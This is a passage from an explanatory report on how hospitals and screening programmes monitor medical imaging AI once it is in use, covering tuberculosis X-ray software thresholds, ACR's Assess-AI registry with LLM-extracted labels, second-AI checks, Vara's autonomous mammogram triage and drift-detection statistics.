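A registry can help a little, since doctors in many countries must report tuberculosis to the authorities. In Jiangshan, China, researchers followed people aged 65 and over through three yearly rounds of X-rays and looked up who appeared in the national tuberculosis system, according to *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening*. Of the 101 confirmed cases, radiologists had marked 46 as suspected tuberculosis, and software run afterwards marked 84. The comparison favours the software because it flagged 12.4% of all X-rays, against the radiologists' 1.2%. Still, the registry identified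 17 cases that the software would have cleared, without anyone re-reading an image. It could not include cases that no doctor had diagnosed, which are the ones screening is meant to find.

### How often the sputum test is wrong

Laboratory tests can give conflicting results, much as radiologists can. Of the 501 South African cases, only 247 were positive on both Xpert and culture. Another 158 were positive on Xpert alone and 96 on culture alone. A programme that relied on Xpert would have missed those 96, or 19% of the cases. Some of the 158 may not have had active disease, because Xpert can also detect DNA left over from tuberculosis the patient has recovered from.

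Some people can't cough up a sample. In Uganda, about one in ten of those asked didn't provide one. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes how researchers can get more samples by having people inhale salty mist, but that is hard to do at a market stall.

A sputum test may also be done too early to detect the disease. *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey* reports on people in Zambia and South Africa who had a high software score but no tuberculosis on sputum tests. Researchers saw 162 of them again after a median of nine months, and ten had developed tuberculosis. Some may have caught it in the meantime, but others probably had early disease that was visible on the X-ray before the laboratory could find it. An audit based on a single sputum test would have counted all ten as false alarms.

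In 17 African surveys, X-rays were abnormal in an average of 83% of people with confirmed tuberculosis, according to *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*. Some people with a normal X-ray and a positive sputum test therefore have disease that no reader could have seen. X-ray screening itself misses these cases, just as mammography misses interval cancers that leave no trace on the image, and somebody has to look at the X-ray to tell them apart from cases the software missed.

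### Testing a sample of cleared people

The obvious way to find the tuberculosis cases the AI missed is to test sputum from a random sample of people who scored below the threshold. This would serve the same purpose as re-reading a sample of cleared X-rays, with a laboratory in place of the radiologist. Sung and colleagues say that testing people with low scores would be useful if resources permit.

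Laboratory testing avoids most of the boredom, bias and drifting standards that affect human reviewers of cleared exams. In Uganda, for instance, the laboratory received samples without the X-ray results.

Cost is the main objection. Scott and colleagues' figures for South Africa imply about $17 per Xpert test and about $4 per X-ray with software. They model how much programmes save by testing only people above a threshold, assuming a population of 10,000, of whom 100 have tuberculosis.

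| Who gets a sputum test | Tests | Cases found | Healthy people wrongly diagnosed | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 198 | $4,698 |
| Score of 5 or more | 5,545 | 59 | 109 | $3,745 |
| Score of 24 or more | 2,987 | 50 | 58 | $2,940 |
| Score of 50 or more | 1,082 | 40 | 20 | $2,207 |

(In the second row, the programme misses 41 people, but the software is responsible for only six of them. The sputum test would have missed the other 35 anyway.)

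In a programme like Uganda's, testing a random sample of 3,000 people below the threshold would cost about $51,000, compared with about $740,000 for testing all of them. The sample would contain about three cases if the true rate among these people was 0.1%, and about nine if it was 0.3%. By the earlier arithmetic for chest X-rays, a perfect test would distinguish these two rates about four times out of five.

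But Xpert, like the imperfect radiologist, could produce far more false alarms than real finds. In the model, 2% of healthy people test positive, so testing 3,000 cleared people would produce about 60 false alarms and find two to six real cases. The true number of false alarms is probably lower. In Uganda, only 0.8% of people with scores just above the threshold tested positive at all, and only 0.6% of cleared people had had tuberculosis before, compared with 12.1% of those who scored 0.5 or more. Still, a programme should confirm the positives by culture, which serves as the adjudicating panel here, before counting them as cases the software missed.

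Sampling is much easier in clinics, where tuberculosis is common. In Dhaka, the best AI program at a sensitivity of 90% would have cleared about 15,400 people, of whom about 360 had a positive test, a miss rate of 2.3%. Testing a sample of 300 cleared patients would cost about $5,000 and find about seven cases. If the screening programme investigated whenever it found 12 or more, it would have a 74% chance of noticing that the miss rate had doubled, and would raise a false alarm about one time in 20 if the rate had not changed. Detecting a doubling from 0.3% with similar confidence took 3,000 chest X-rays.

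However, the sample has to be planned in advance. A radiologist can re-read a stored X-ray years later, but staff have to collect sputum while the person is there, and someone who feels well and has just had a normal X-ray may see no reason to provide it.

### The price of a local threshold

Programmes also need sputum tests to choose the threshold, because the same threshold can catch a different share of cases in different places. In Dhaka, CAD4TB version 7 reached a sensitivity of 90% at a threshold of 50, the manufacturer's setting. In the South African communities, the same version and threshold caught only 62.1% of cases, and the threshold had to fall to 5 to reach 90%. A survey in Lesotho that Scott and colleagues cite arrived at a threshold of 9. The patients in Dhaka had mostly come to a clinic because of symptoms, and they probably had more advanced disease.

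Products differ from each other as well. At a threshold of 0.8 in Dhaka, one program caught 93.0% of the cases and another 35.4%.

WHO has a toolkit for setting the threshold locally. For a sensitivity of 90%, give or take 5 points, the number of confirmed cases a programme needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

and Scott and colleagues, who worked from the toolkit, put the minimum at 138 cases and 138 people without tuberculosis. The expensive part is finding the cases. To calibrate the software without bias, the programme has to test people regardless of their score until it has found enough. Where 15% of patients have tuberculosis, as in Dhaka, that takes about 900 sputum tests, or $15,000 at the South African price. Where 1% have it, it takes about 13,800 tests and more than $230,000, even if Xpert finds every case.

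Few programmes can pay that, so some calibrate against something cheaper. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Tondo, a poor district of Manila. The project began with a threshold of 25 because it sent 35% of people for sputum tests, the same share as the radiologists on site had sent. Two weeks later the share had risen to 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. After eight months the team raised it again, to 32, partly because of feedback from staff and other stakeholders. The share sent for testing then fell below 25%.

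This kept the work manageable, and the project found 633 cases among 14,739 people. But the share of screened people with a positive test fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the last change. Either tuberculosis was less common among the people who came, or the new threshold was missing up to one case in seven. The team couldn't tell which because it had tested only people above the threshold. Sputum tests for a few hundred people who scored between 28 and 32 would probably have shown which.

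Scott and colleagues advise screening programmes to re-examine the threshold after every new version of the software, and Qin and colleagues note that new versions come out almost every year. These checks don't always require new sputum tests. Qin and colleagues ran software from around 2020 on X-rays that were at least four years old, because the test results were already on file. A screening programme that has tested everyone once can reuse its X-rays and results for each update, provided it never gives the images to the software's maker for training. As with other stored images, a new population or X-ray machine still requires new samples.

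## The Assess-AI registry, which takes its labels from radiologists' reports

A sputum test can show whether someone has tuberculosis without anybody looking at the X-ray again. For most of what imaging software looks for, such as a misplaced tube, hospitals have no such test and no outcome registry. But when a radiologist reads the exam, they write a report. In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, launched Assess-AI, a national registry built on these reports (ACR, 2024).

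According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a hospital sends the registry technical details of the exam, the imaging AI's result, the patient's demographics, and the text of the radiologist's report with identifying details removed. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, then answers a question about the report, such as "does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage?", meaning bleeding inside the skull. Its answer, positive or negative, is the label the registry compares with the imaging AI's result. ACR calls this label "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has annotated the exam, and acknowledges that LLMs can invent things and be overconfident.

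The registry sends each hospital a concordance rate, the share of exams on which the AI and the label agree. A monthly chart shows the hospital's rate next to the national rate for the same finding and product (ACR, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*, 2025). Hospitals can't see each other's figures. If concordance falls, they can check whether the fall began with a particular scanner or software version. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes the last step, in which a local reviewer opens the images, the report and the AI's output side by side and decides why the AI and the report disagree.

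When a disease is rare, the concordance rate can barely change even if the software misses many more cases. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 head CT scans a year, 500 of them with bleeding, and its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The software and the reports agree on 94.75% of the scans. If the sensitivity drops to 80%, the software misses 100 scans with bleeding instead of 50, but concordance falls only to 94.25%. A hospital should therefore count separately the cases that only the radiologist found. Comparing a hospital's rate with the national rate could also miss a bad update that reached every hospital at once, because both rates would fall.

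By 2026 the registry covered 12 uses of imaging AI, including the detection of blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs and broken necks, according to ACR. Only four health systems were fully connected when Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* appeared, with dozens more signing up. Participation may grow, because ACR has announced an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI. The programme will assess continuous performance monitoring, among other things, and will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Any regular monitoring would be progress for many hospitals, since ten of the 16 radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed were not yet monitoring their AI.

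Assess-AI is much faster than a cancer registry and covers findings that no cancer registry records. But its labels come from radiologists' reports, so they can't show that a radiologist was wrong, as a pathologist's diagnosis can.

### How well language models read reports

Coombs and colleagues explain how Assess-AI extracts its labels but give no error rates for them. A different team ran the most detailed test of the method. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, which first appeared in October 2025, used 29,766 head CT scans from 14 American hospitals. A commercial program from Viz.ai had checked every scan for bleeding and flagged 4.9% of them. Nine LLMs, eight of them open models that a hospital can run on its own computers, then read each report's impression (the short summary at the end) and answered whether it described acute bleeding.

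Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the impressions by hand. They took every case in which the LLMs' majority answer disagreed with the Viz.ai program, plus a small number in which the two agreed. In 236 cases (14%), the radiologists couldn't tell from the text whether the patient had a bleed, for instance because it said only that nothing had changed. The team left these out and scored the LLMs on the other 1,490.

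Llama 3.3, the best model on most measures, correctly classified 85% of the reports that described bleeding and 72% of those that didn't. It misread about 310 reports, a fifth of those checked. The smallest model did no better than chance. A recurring mistake was counting scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull, which the prompt had not explicitly ruled out.

These error rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary reports, because the radiologists mostly checked cases of disagreement. In a larger study by Rohren and colleagues, which the paper summarises, GPT-4o read 332,809 head CT reports from 37 practices. Reviewers compared 200 of them with the images and found one false negative and no ambiguous reports. But all 200 came from scans that the detection software had flagged, so the check provides little evidence about reports on scans the software passed as normal.

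So LLMs probably read most reports correctly and make mistakes on the vague ones. But an audit depends heavily on the cases where the software and the LLM's label disagree, and vague reports are more common among those cases. If a report says "no change" for a patient with a known bleed and the LLM labels it "negative", the software's correct alarm counts as an error.

The choice of LLM also changed how good the Viz.ai program appeared to be. The program was scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It scored 0.52 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.57 with the majority vote of all nine LLMs, although the program and the scans were the same. Switching to a new LLM could therefore make accuracy appear to change at every hospital, so a registry should first run both the old and new LLMs on the same past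 reports.

In an earlier comparison, *Evaluation of Llama2 and Llama3*, Dapamede (2024) found that LLMs could tell whether a report described a bleed or a lung clot, but none could reliably extract the subtype. Newer models will probably do better, but until someone shows that they do, labels from reports are more suitable for counting misses than for grading their severity.

### Why the labels disappear for cleared exams

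Even if the LLM never misread a report, the registry would count it as agreement when the software and the radiologist missed the same finding, such as the faint pneumonia in the Danish study. Because the LLM takes the labels from radiologists' reports, they contain the radiologists' errors as well as its own.

For cleared exams, Assess-AI would still receive the software's result, but the LLM would have no radiologist's report to read. ACR's dashboard for hospital groups shows a result without a report as an incomplete record, a feature meant for spotting failures in data transfer. The registry could keep monitoring the flagged exams, but as the first section's example showed, those look almost the same when the software starts to miss five times as many patients.

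ChestLink and similar products write their own report for each exam they clear. If a hospital sent these reports to a registry along with the others, the LLM would label them normal, which would match the software's result every time. With 20,000 cleared X-rays and 60 misses a year, the hospital would record 20,000 agreements, including the 60 misses, and its concordance rate would probably rise when radiologists stopped checking these exams. A registry that accepts data from such hospitals needs a record of whether a radiologist or software wrote each report.

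### When AI drafts the report

The same problem arises in a milder form when a radiologist does read the exam but starts from an AI draft. In Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, Christoph Wald, a senior ACR official, said the products now spreading through radiology include software that generates impressions or whole reports.

*Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology* (Kottler, 2024) shows how often errors in AI drafts survive a radiologist's editing. Kottler's employer, the American group Radiology Partners, used an LLM to write the impression from the findings that a radiologist had dictated. In a random sample of 3,000 reports, 4.8% of the drafts contained a clinically significant error, and 1.0% still did after the radiologist had edited them. Editing removed about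 four errors in five, and the rest went into the record under a radiologist's name.

One of the most common errors was leaving out something the radiologist had described, which happened in 1.3% of drafts. If a registry's LLM reads only the impression (the report's summary), as in the study of head CT scans, it can record an exam as normal because the LLM that drafted the impression left out an abnormality the radiologist saw. Having the registry's LLM read the full report would avoid this.

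Drafts that AI writes from the images are a bigger problem, because the radiologist sees the AI's opinion before forming one. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed, the detection software flags 90 of them, and the radiologists confirm all 90.

| | Radiologists write their own reports | Radiologists edit drafts based on the same software |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 10 bleeds the software missed, reported by radiologists | 9 | 5 |
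| Bleeds according to the registry | 99 | 95 |
| Software's sensitivity according to the registry | 91% | 95% |
| Software's true sensitivity | 90% | 90% |

In this example, four more patients go undiagnosed, yet the software appears to have improved. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the error follows from how the registry works. A weaker form of the problem already exists wherever radiologists see the AI's result before writing their reports, as they did in the study of 14 hospitals, which acknowledges the resulting bias.

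ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* describes research ACR has started on how to monitor software that drafts reports. According to ACR's *PA House Passes AI Healthcare Legislation*, Wald has also argued that generative AI, the kind that writes text, needs expert evaluation alongside the registry. The AI-free days described earlier would give a hospital some reports that the AI has not influenced, but the hospital would lose the time that drafting saves.

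### Later reports on the same patients

Defenders of report-based labels can reply that a patient's record rarely ends with a cleared X-ray. Besides the later CT scans already mentioned, it may include another X-ray or doctors' notes from a hospital stay. LLMs can read all this text cheaply, so they can be used to search for missed pneumonias and fractures that no registry collects.

This could be very efficient. Suppose that at the hospital with 20,000 cleared X-rays and 60 misses, 2,000 patients have a later record within a month, including 15 of the 60 whose X-rays were misses. If an LLM picks out 13 of those 15 and wrongly picks out 1% of the rest, reviewers would have about 33 X-rays to read. They would need to re-read more than 4,000 X-rays chosen at random to find 13 misses.

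The other 47 patients either have no later record or were missed by the LLM, and the hospital can't tell how many such patients there are. Because of verification bias, 13 known misses could mean a true total of 20 or 200, so the search can't replace a random sample for measuring how often the software is wrong. The later documents will become less independent as AI drafts more of the CT reports too.

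### A second AI as the reference

A hospital could instead have a second program read the cleared exams. This needs no radiologist's report, and boredom doesn't make a program less accurate after thousands of normal images, as it can a person.

Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, tested a version of this that they call predictive divergence. They ran three commercial programs on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic to look for consolidation, a dense patch in the lung that is often pneumonia. For each period, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each pair of programs, using the formula given earlier. As in the abstract mentioned earlier, they took close agreement as a sign of accuracy, and they set the limit for concern at a divergence of 0.2.

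| Programs compared | August–October 2019 | February–May 2020 | June 2020, first COVID-19 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.12 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.17 |
| B and C | 0.59 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.23 |

In June 2020 program A began to agree less with B and more with C. By the team's rule, A had become less accurate compared with B and more accurate compared with C. The team's explanation is that C had always called too many X-rays positive, and during the pandemic enough patients really had consolidation to make C look right, so it agreed more with the others without having improved. The method detected a change, but only a check against the patients' actual condition could show whether any program had become less accurate.

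The calculation also compares the overall distribution of scores, not the answers for individual patients. If two programs each flag 100 of 1,000 X-rays with the same scores, their divergence is zero, even if they flagged entirely different patients.

Comparing the programs exam by exam is more useful. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes one such method, tested on 2,919 scans, in which a group of other models reads the same head CT to indicate how much to trust the commercial program's answer.

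Suppose the second program flags half of the 60 misses among the 20,000 cleared X-rays, and 5% of the normal ones. Radiologists would read about 1,030 X-rays and, if they made no mistakes, find 30 missed patients. A random sample of the same size would contain about three. A second AI is probably the best tool available for choosing which exams a person should look at.

A second AI is a much weaker reference because it doesn't reveal the 30 patients whom both programs missed. There is good reason to expect shared misses, since several of the large public collections of chest X-rays used for training took their labels from radiologists' reports, and programs trained on them may have learned to overlook the same things. If a new scanner caused both programs to miss the same 60 additional patients, the radiologists reading the second program's flags would still find 30 missed patients. Random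 sampling would at least show a rise, from three misses per thousand to six. A hospital that uses a second AI therefore still needs people to read a random sample of the exams that both programs cleared.

Kottler lists further drawbacks of checking one AI against others, including cost and technical difficulty, and warns that it may not detect drift unless the other models are retrained. She compares six monitoring strategies, including expert review, which she describes as accurate and able to detect automation bias, but intermittent and expensive.

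### Where Mayo Clinic gets its labels

Large hospital groups with their own AI teams can also get labels from the corrections that staff make as they work. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs, measure them or improve images, and none reads an exam alone.

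For four algorithms, radiologists see the result in a special viewer and accept it, reject it or send it to a specialist for correction. For another four, imaging specialists check and correct the outlines before doctors use them, for example to plan an operation. Mayo keeps the corrected outlines for three algorithms, so the team can measure how far off the AI's outlines were and whether the error depends on scanner settings. For the remaining algorithms, staff look at the output and can report errors through the hospital's ticket system, but nobody records a verdict.

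Automatic monitoring at Mayo has mainly caught technical faults. For example, weekly runs of one brain-imaging algorithm fell to zero because a scan series had been renamed and its images no longer reached the algorithm. Cook and colleagues say that finding wrong results, as opposed to missing ones, requires a person.

Staff verdicts are not always reliable either. The number of recorded verdicts on one body-composition algorithm once jumped because a new user, while working with a different algorithm, had been responding to its results by mistake. Still, these labels take little extra work, since a surgeon needs a correct outline and somebody would have fixed it anyway. Nobody has a similar reason to correct a false "normal" result on a chest X-ray, because the referring doctor who reads it usually has no cause to open the image.

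## Vara's autonomous mammogram triage, monitored by automatic signals

At Mayo Clinic, automatic monitoring mostly caught technical faults, and people had to find the wrong answers. Vara, a Berlin company, relies much more on automatic monitoring. On 2 September 2026 it received a European certificate for what it calls autonomous triage, the first certificate that lets software report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. Vara credits its monitoring system for the certificate.

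According to Vara (2026), the software reports only exams it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads every other exam. The certificate is in risk class IIb, like ChestLink's, and covers organised screening but not women who come in with symptoms. A programme can choose what share of exams the software clears. Vara's *Decision Referral*, which explains the triage method, gives the lowest-scored 50% or 70% as examples.

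The company had received an intermediate certificate in October 2025, which allows its software to replace one of the two radiologists (Vara, 2025). The main evidence for both certificates is PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software's help and 5.7 without it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* objects that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, not the autonomous triage that the new certificate allows. The radiologists also chose when to use the software. RT Medical, a trade site, adds that no peer-reviewed study has yet evaluated autonomous triage in live use.

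The Norwegian archive study by Hovda and colleagues provides some independent evidence on clearing, though. Radiologists had caught 0.15 cancers per 1,000 among the exams that Vara's software scored lowest. That rate is low, but like a silent trial, the study shows how the software performed with the scanners and patients of the time.

### What national programmes allow

The certificate allows Vara to sell autonomous triage, but each country decides whether its screening programme may use it. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, doesn't expect programmes to adopt it immediately. The Next Web notes that guidelines had nothing to regulate until such a product existed.

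Vara says more than half of Germany's screening programme runs on its system, but two independent doctors have so far had to read every German exam, according to the medical news site DocCheck. The G-BA, the committee that decides what German public health insurance covers, sets the rules. The G-BA (2025) wrote in a statement to Germany's radiation protection office that changes to reading and quality assurance must directly affect the balance of benefit and harm in screening. A proposal to drop both readers for most women would therefore probably need its own assessment.

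In Britain, a 2022 review for the National Screening Committee found too little evidence for any use of AI in routine breast screening, and the radiation rules require a person to be involved regardless. Vara says that in April 2026 Italy became the first European country to formally recommend AI in organised mammography screening (Vara), but the recommendation may not extend to AI reading alone.

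### What ATMON watches

Vara's monitoring system is called ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. By Vara's own account, it does the following:

- sets and tracks the operating point at each site
- tracks changes in mammography equipment
- checks system health and daily performance signals
- watches the cancer detection rate and the recall rate
- returns a site to full radiologist reading when the signals leave set limits

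Vara has tracked every clinical case since 2019, a total of 7.2 million reads according to its *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening*. Most hospitals have far fewer. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) concludes that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring.

Vara's public descriptions of ATMON don't include the limits, the daily signals or how often a site has gone back to full reading. Vara also doesn't mention radiologists re-reading any cleared exams. It is unclear from the announcement, Muff's post, the product site and the press coverage whether anyone does this. Vara may do it without advertising it, or a screening programme could arrange it independently.

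Vara's *The Difference is in the Data* describes the monitoring in more detail, but for a service in which radiologists see every exam. Once a quarter, Vara's staff review with each radiologist how often the radiologist overruled the software, and compare the decisions with biopsy results. Staff also compare the software's scores for proven cancers with its scores for exams that never reached the consensus conference, where radiologists discuss suspicious cases.

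Most of these signals stop working for cleared exams. No radiologist reads them, so nobody can overrule the software, and a woman with an all-clear doesn't get a biopsy unless she develops symptoms. Comparing the scores of proven cancers and normal exams may even become misleading. Screening can now detect only cancers that score above the threshold, so low-scoring ones drop out of the group of proven cancers. The software then seems to separate cancers from normal exams better than it did before. Vara's link to the cancer registry still works, but data on interval cancers take years to arrive.

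ATMON is also "run by us", as Vara's product site puts it, and sites learn of its findings and decisions in review sessions. Vara has a commercial interest in keeping sites on autonomous triage, though a scandal over missed cancers would cost it much more. Luis and colleagues argue that hospitals need independent monitoring alongside the vendor's. (Luis works for Newton's Tree, the company behind the independent platform they tested.)

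Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. According to The Next Web, that requirement starts applying to medical devices on 2 August 2028.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

Radiologists in north-east Scotland have already had the kind of equipment change that ATMON is meant to catch. De Vries and colleagues, who later ran the GEMINI study there, described it in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023). They tested Mia, a program from the British company Kheiron, on 55,916 screening exams from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia scores each exam from 0 to 1 and suggests recalling the woman if the score reaches a threshold. The study used past exams, so Mia's suggestions did not affect anyone's care.

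At the manufacturer's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the radiologists had recalled. The exams came from five machines of a single model that nobody had tested Mia on before, so Kheiron used a sample of exams with known outcomes to calculate a new threshold for the site. The team then plotted Mia's recall rate by month and found that it had jumped on four of the machines, at a different time on each. Mia had not changed, but the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

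| | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First radiologist's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First radiologist's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First radiologist's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

(The Royal College's summary, mentioned at the start, has the upgrade raising recalls to nearly 50%. That figure came from the standard threshold, and the upgrade's effect was the threefold jump in the table.)

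The upgrade didn't harm the radiologists' reading, so comparing their recall rate with Mia's would have shown that the problem lay between the machine and the AI. Mia's recall rate alone would have revealed a problem almost at once. On a machine that takes 50 exams a day, Mia would have flagged five or six a day before the upgrade and about 15 afterwards. The version number is also stored with each image, so a monitor that checked it would have detected the upgrade on the first exam.

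Staff might not notice if the AI instead began clearing more exams, because this would only shorten their worklists. A system like ATMON should detect a large shift of this kind just as fast, since the share of cleared exams would jump.

A smaller mistake would have been much harder to see. Kheiron ended up with two thresholds, 0.27 for version 1.7 and 0.43 for version 1.8. One of the five machines, a mobile unit, never got the upgrade. If the service had used 0.43 on all five, any cancer on the mobile unit that scored between 0.27 and 0.43 would have passed as normal. Somebody watching each machine separately might have noticed the unit's recall rate fall. But the unit had only 839 exams and five cancers in the data used to test the thresholds, so the loss of one or two cancers would have looked like chance.

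Correcting the recall rate also made Mia miss more cancers. On 45,444 exams that Kheiron hadn't used to set the thresholds, the new ones cut Mia's recalls from 48.3% to 13.0%, but they also reduced the cancers it caught from 298 to 277, out of 303. A monitor that tracked only recall rates would show the drop in recalls but not the 21 additional missed cancers. De Vries and colleagues could count them because radiologists had read every exam and found them.

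The same study shows that recalls are much easier to measure than misses. With the new thresholds, Mia's recall rate ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% across the five machines, a difference far too large to be chance. Its sensitivity ranged from 83.9% to 100%, but the team couldn't tell whether those differences were real. The sample included only 31 cancers from the machine with the lowest sensitivity.

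Setting a threshold also requires cancers. For the upgraded machines, Kheiron used 97, including 35 that the team supplied because there were too few. A site that finds 65 cancers a year would need a year and a half to collect 97. A site where AI already clears exams no longer finds the cancers below its threshold, so it can't tell from its own screening results whether the threshold is too high. Vara says that ATMON tunes each site's threshold but doesn't say which cancers it uses.

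### Drift signals that need no labels

Because new cancer cases accumulate slowly, researchers have tried to detect drift from the images and the software's outputs alone. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for chest X-rays. It compares recent exams with those from a reference period in which the software's accuracy is known, using the information stored with each image (such as the patient's age and the machine settings), the image's appearance as summarised by a neural network, and the software's scores.

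For each numerical feature, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If $F_R(x)$ is the share of reference exams with a value of at most $x$, and $F_t(x)$ is the same share among recent exams, then

$$D = \max_x \left| F_R(x) - F_t(x) \right|$$

If 20% of the patients in the reference period were 55 or younger and 35% are now, $D$ is at least 0.15. A similar test applies to categories such as sex. The method then combines all the results into a single score.

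When the team introduced artificial drift into a stream of Spanish X-rays, this score followed the software's accuracy closely. But they assumed that only the inputs would change (covariate shift), not the relation between an image and its correct answer (concept shift). As an example of concept shift, Soin and colleagues describe software that predicts from an X-ray whether a COVID-19 patient will die. As treatment improves, the same image means a lower risk, so the predictions get worse although the images look no different.

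Real drift was less orderly. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested an improved version, MMC+, on all 90,581 chest X-ray exams that Massachusetts General Hospital took from July 2019 to June 2021. A language model extracted the correct answers from the radiologists' reports. The team set the alarm at a drift score of 10, based on the stable reference period.

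The score stayed low until the pandemic, climbed from mid-March 2020 and never returned to its old level. There were no false alarms before Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March. The score passed 10 about 27 days after the declaration, partly because each score covered 30 days of exams. The method reliably detected a change, but it couldn't show what this meant for accuracy.

| Finding | What happened to accuracy in the pandemic | Share of periods with accuracy in its usual range, drift score below 10 | Same, drift score 10 or more |
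|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Fell and stayed low | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity (cloudy lung) | Improved from May 2020 | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | Improved slightly | 91% | 51% |
| Pneumothorax | Fluctuated, as it had before | 100% | 100% |

The same alarm therefore occurred when accuracy fell, rose or stayed the same, depending on the finding. Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign that performance has shifted, and recommend using it to decide when to audit the software. An audit needs correct answers, and somebody would have to provide them for cleared exams.

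The reverse, a loss of accuracy with hardly any change in the data, is the greater danger in breast screening. Suppose a site screens 10,000 women a year and the software clears 70% of them. If five cancers that used to score just above the threshold now score just below it, the share of cleared exams rises from 70% to 70.05%. That share varies by about half a percentage point from year to year by chance alone. More than 99% of the exams are normal, so comparing whole distributions mostly compares normal exams with each other.

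Luis and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring in ordinary conditions at one hospital trust. Their platform, FAMOS, flagged 78 of 898 chest X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of these had a real image problem, such as a badly positioned patient. Staff can correct many of these problems. FAMOS also signalled four shifts in the outputs of two AI products, with two findings coming up more often than expected and two less often. Some of these signals may be false alarms, because each chart had a 5% chance of one and the team ran two charts for every finding of each product. The study had no reference standard to show whether either product had become less accurate.

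### Sixty-five cancers a year

ATMON also tracks the cancer detection rate, which is based on biopsies and so is a better measure than any drift score. But a single site finds few cancers, so its rate varies considerably by chance. Suppose the site with 10,000 exams a year normally finds 65 cancers, close to the German average. The standard deviation is about 8 ($\sqrt{65}$), so any count from 49 to 81, within two standard deviations, would be unremarkable.

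At the Norwegian rate, the software would wrongly clear about one cancer a year that radiologists would have caught. If a fault raised this to six, the site would find 60 cancers a year instead of 65. If Vara returned the site to full reading whenever the site found 51 or fewer cancers in a year, there would be a false alarm in 4% of years without a fault, and this fault would set off the alarm in about 14% of years. For the alarm to have an 80% chance of catching a fault within a year, the fault would have to make the site find about 19 fewer cancers a year, nearly 30% of the total.

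The recall rate is even less useful for detecting the fault. The site recalls about 410 women a year, give or take 20, and the fault would lower that number by five.

Re-reading cleared exams would show the same fault more clearly, because the missed cancers are all in that group.

| What the site counts in a year | Normal | With the fault | Alarm at | False alarm | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
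| Cancers found by screening | 65 | 60 | 51 or fewer | 4% | 14% |
| Cancers in a random 1,400 cleared exams | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 or more | 2% | 34% |
| Cancers in all 7,000 cleared exams | 1 | 6 | 4 or more | 2% | 85% |

Reviewing a sample of 1,400, a fifth of the cleared exams, still misses the fault in two years out of three. This works better than monitoring the detection rate, but a single site of this size can't check its software well by either method.

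Vara could notice a fall in its cancer detection rate sooner by pooling exams from all its sites. By the formula used earlier for interval cancers, noticing a fall from 6.5 to 6.0 cancers per 1,000 takes about 157,000 exams, or nearly 16 years at one site. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, so its sites together would have enough exams within a month. The pooled rate is therefore a good check on the software itself, for instance after a bad update, but a fault caused by one site's machines would be hidden in the average.

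Detection rates also change for other reasons. The G-BA is considering lowering the minimum age for German screening from 50, according to its *Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie* (2026). Younger women have fewer cancers, so the rate would fall even if the software worked perfectly. Vara would therefore have to compare women of the same age.

Other changes in screening can also hide missed cancers. PRAIM suggests that AI support for radiologists might add ten detected cancers per 10,000 women. A site that introduced this support when it started clearing exams automatically could miss five cancers a year through wrong clearance and still, much like Córdoba, report a higher detection rate than before.

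### Returning to full human reading

Returning a site to full reading is still a sensible safeguard, because every woman from that day on gets the same double reading as before, even if nobody knows what went wrong. Muff compares autonomous triage to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots when needed. The comparison is imperfect because an aeroplane's instruments measure its height directly, while most of ATMON's signals are only loosely related to the number of missed cancers.

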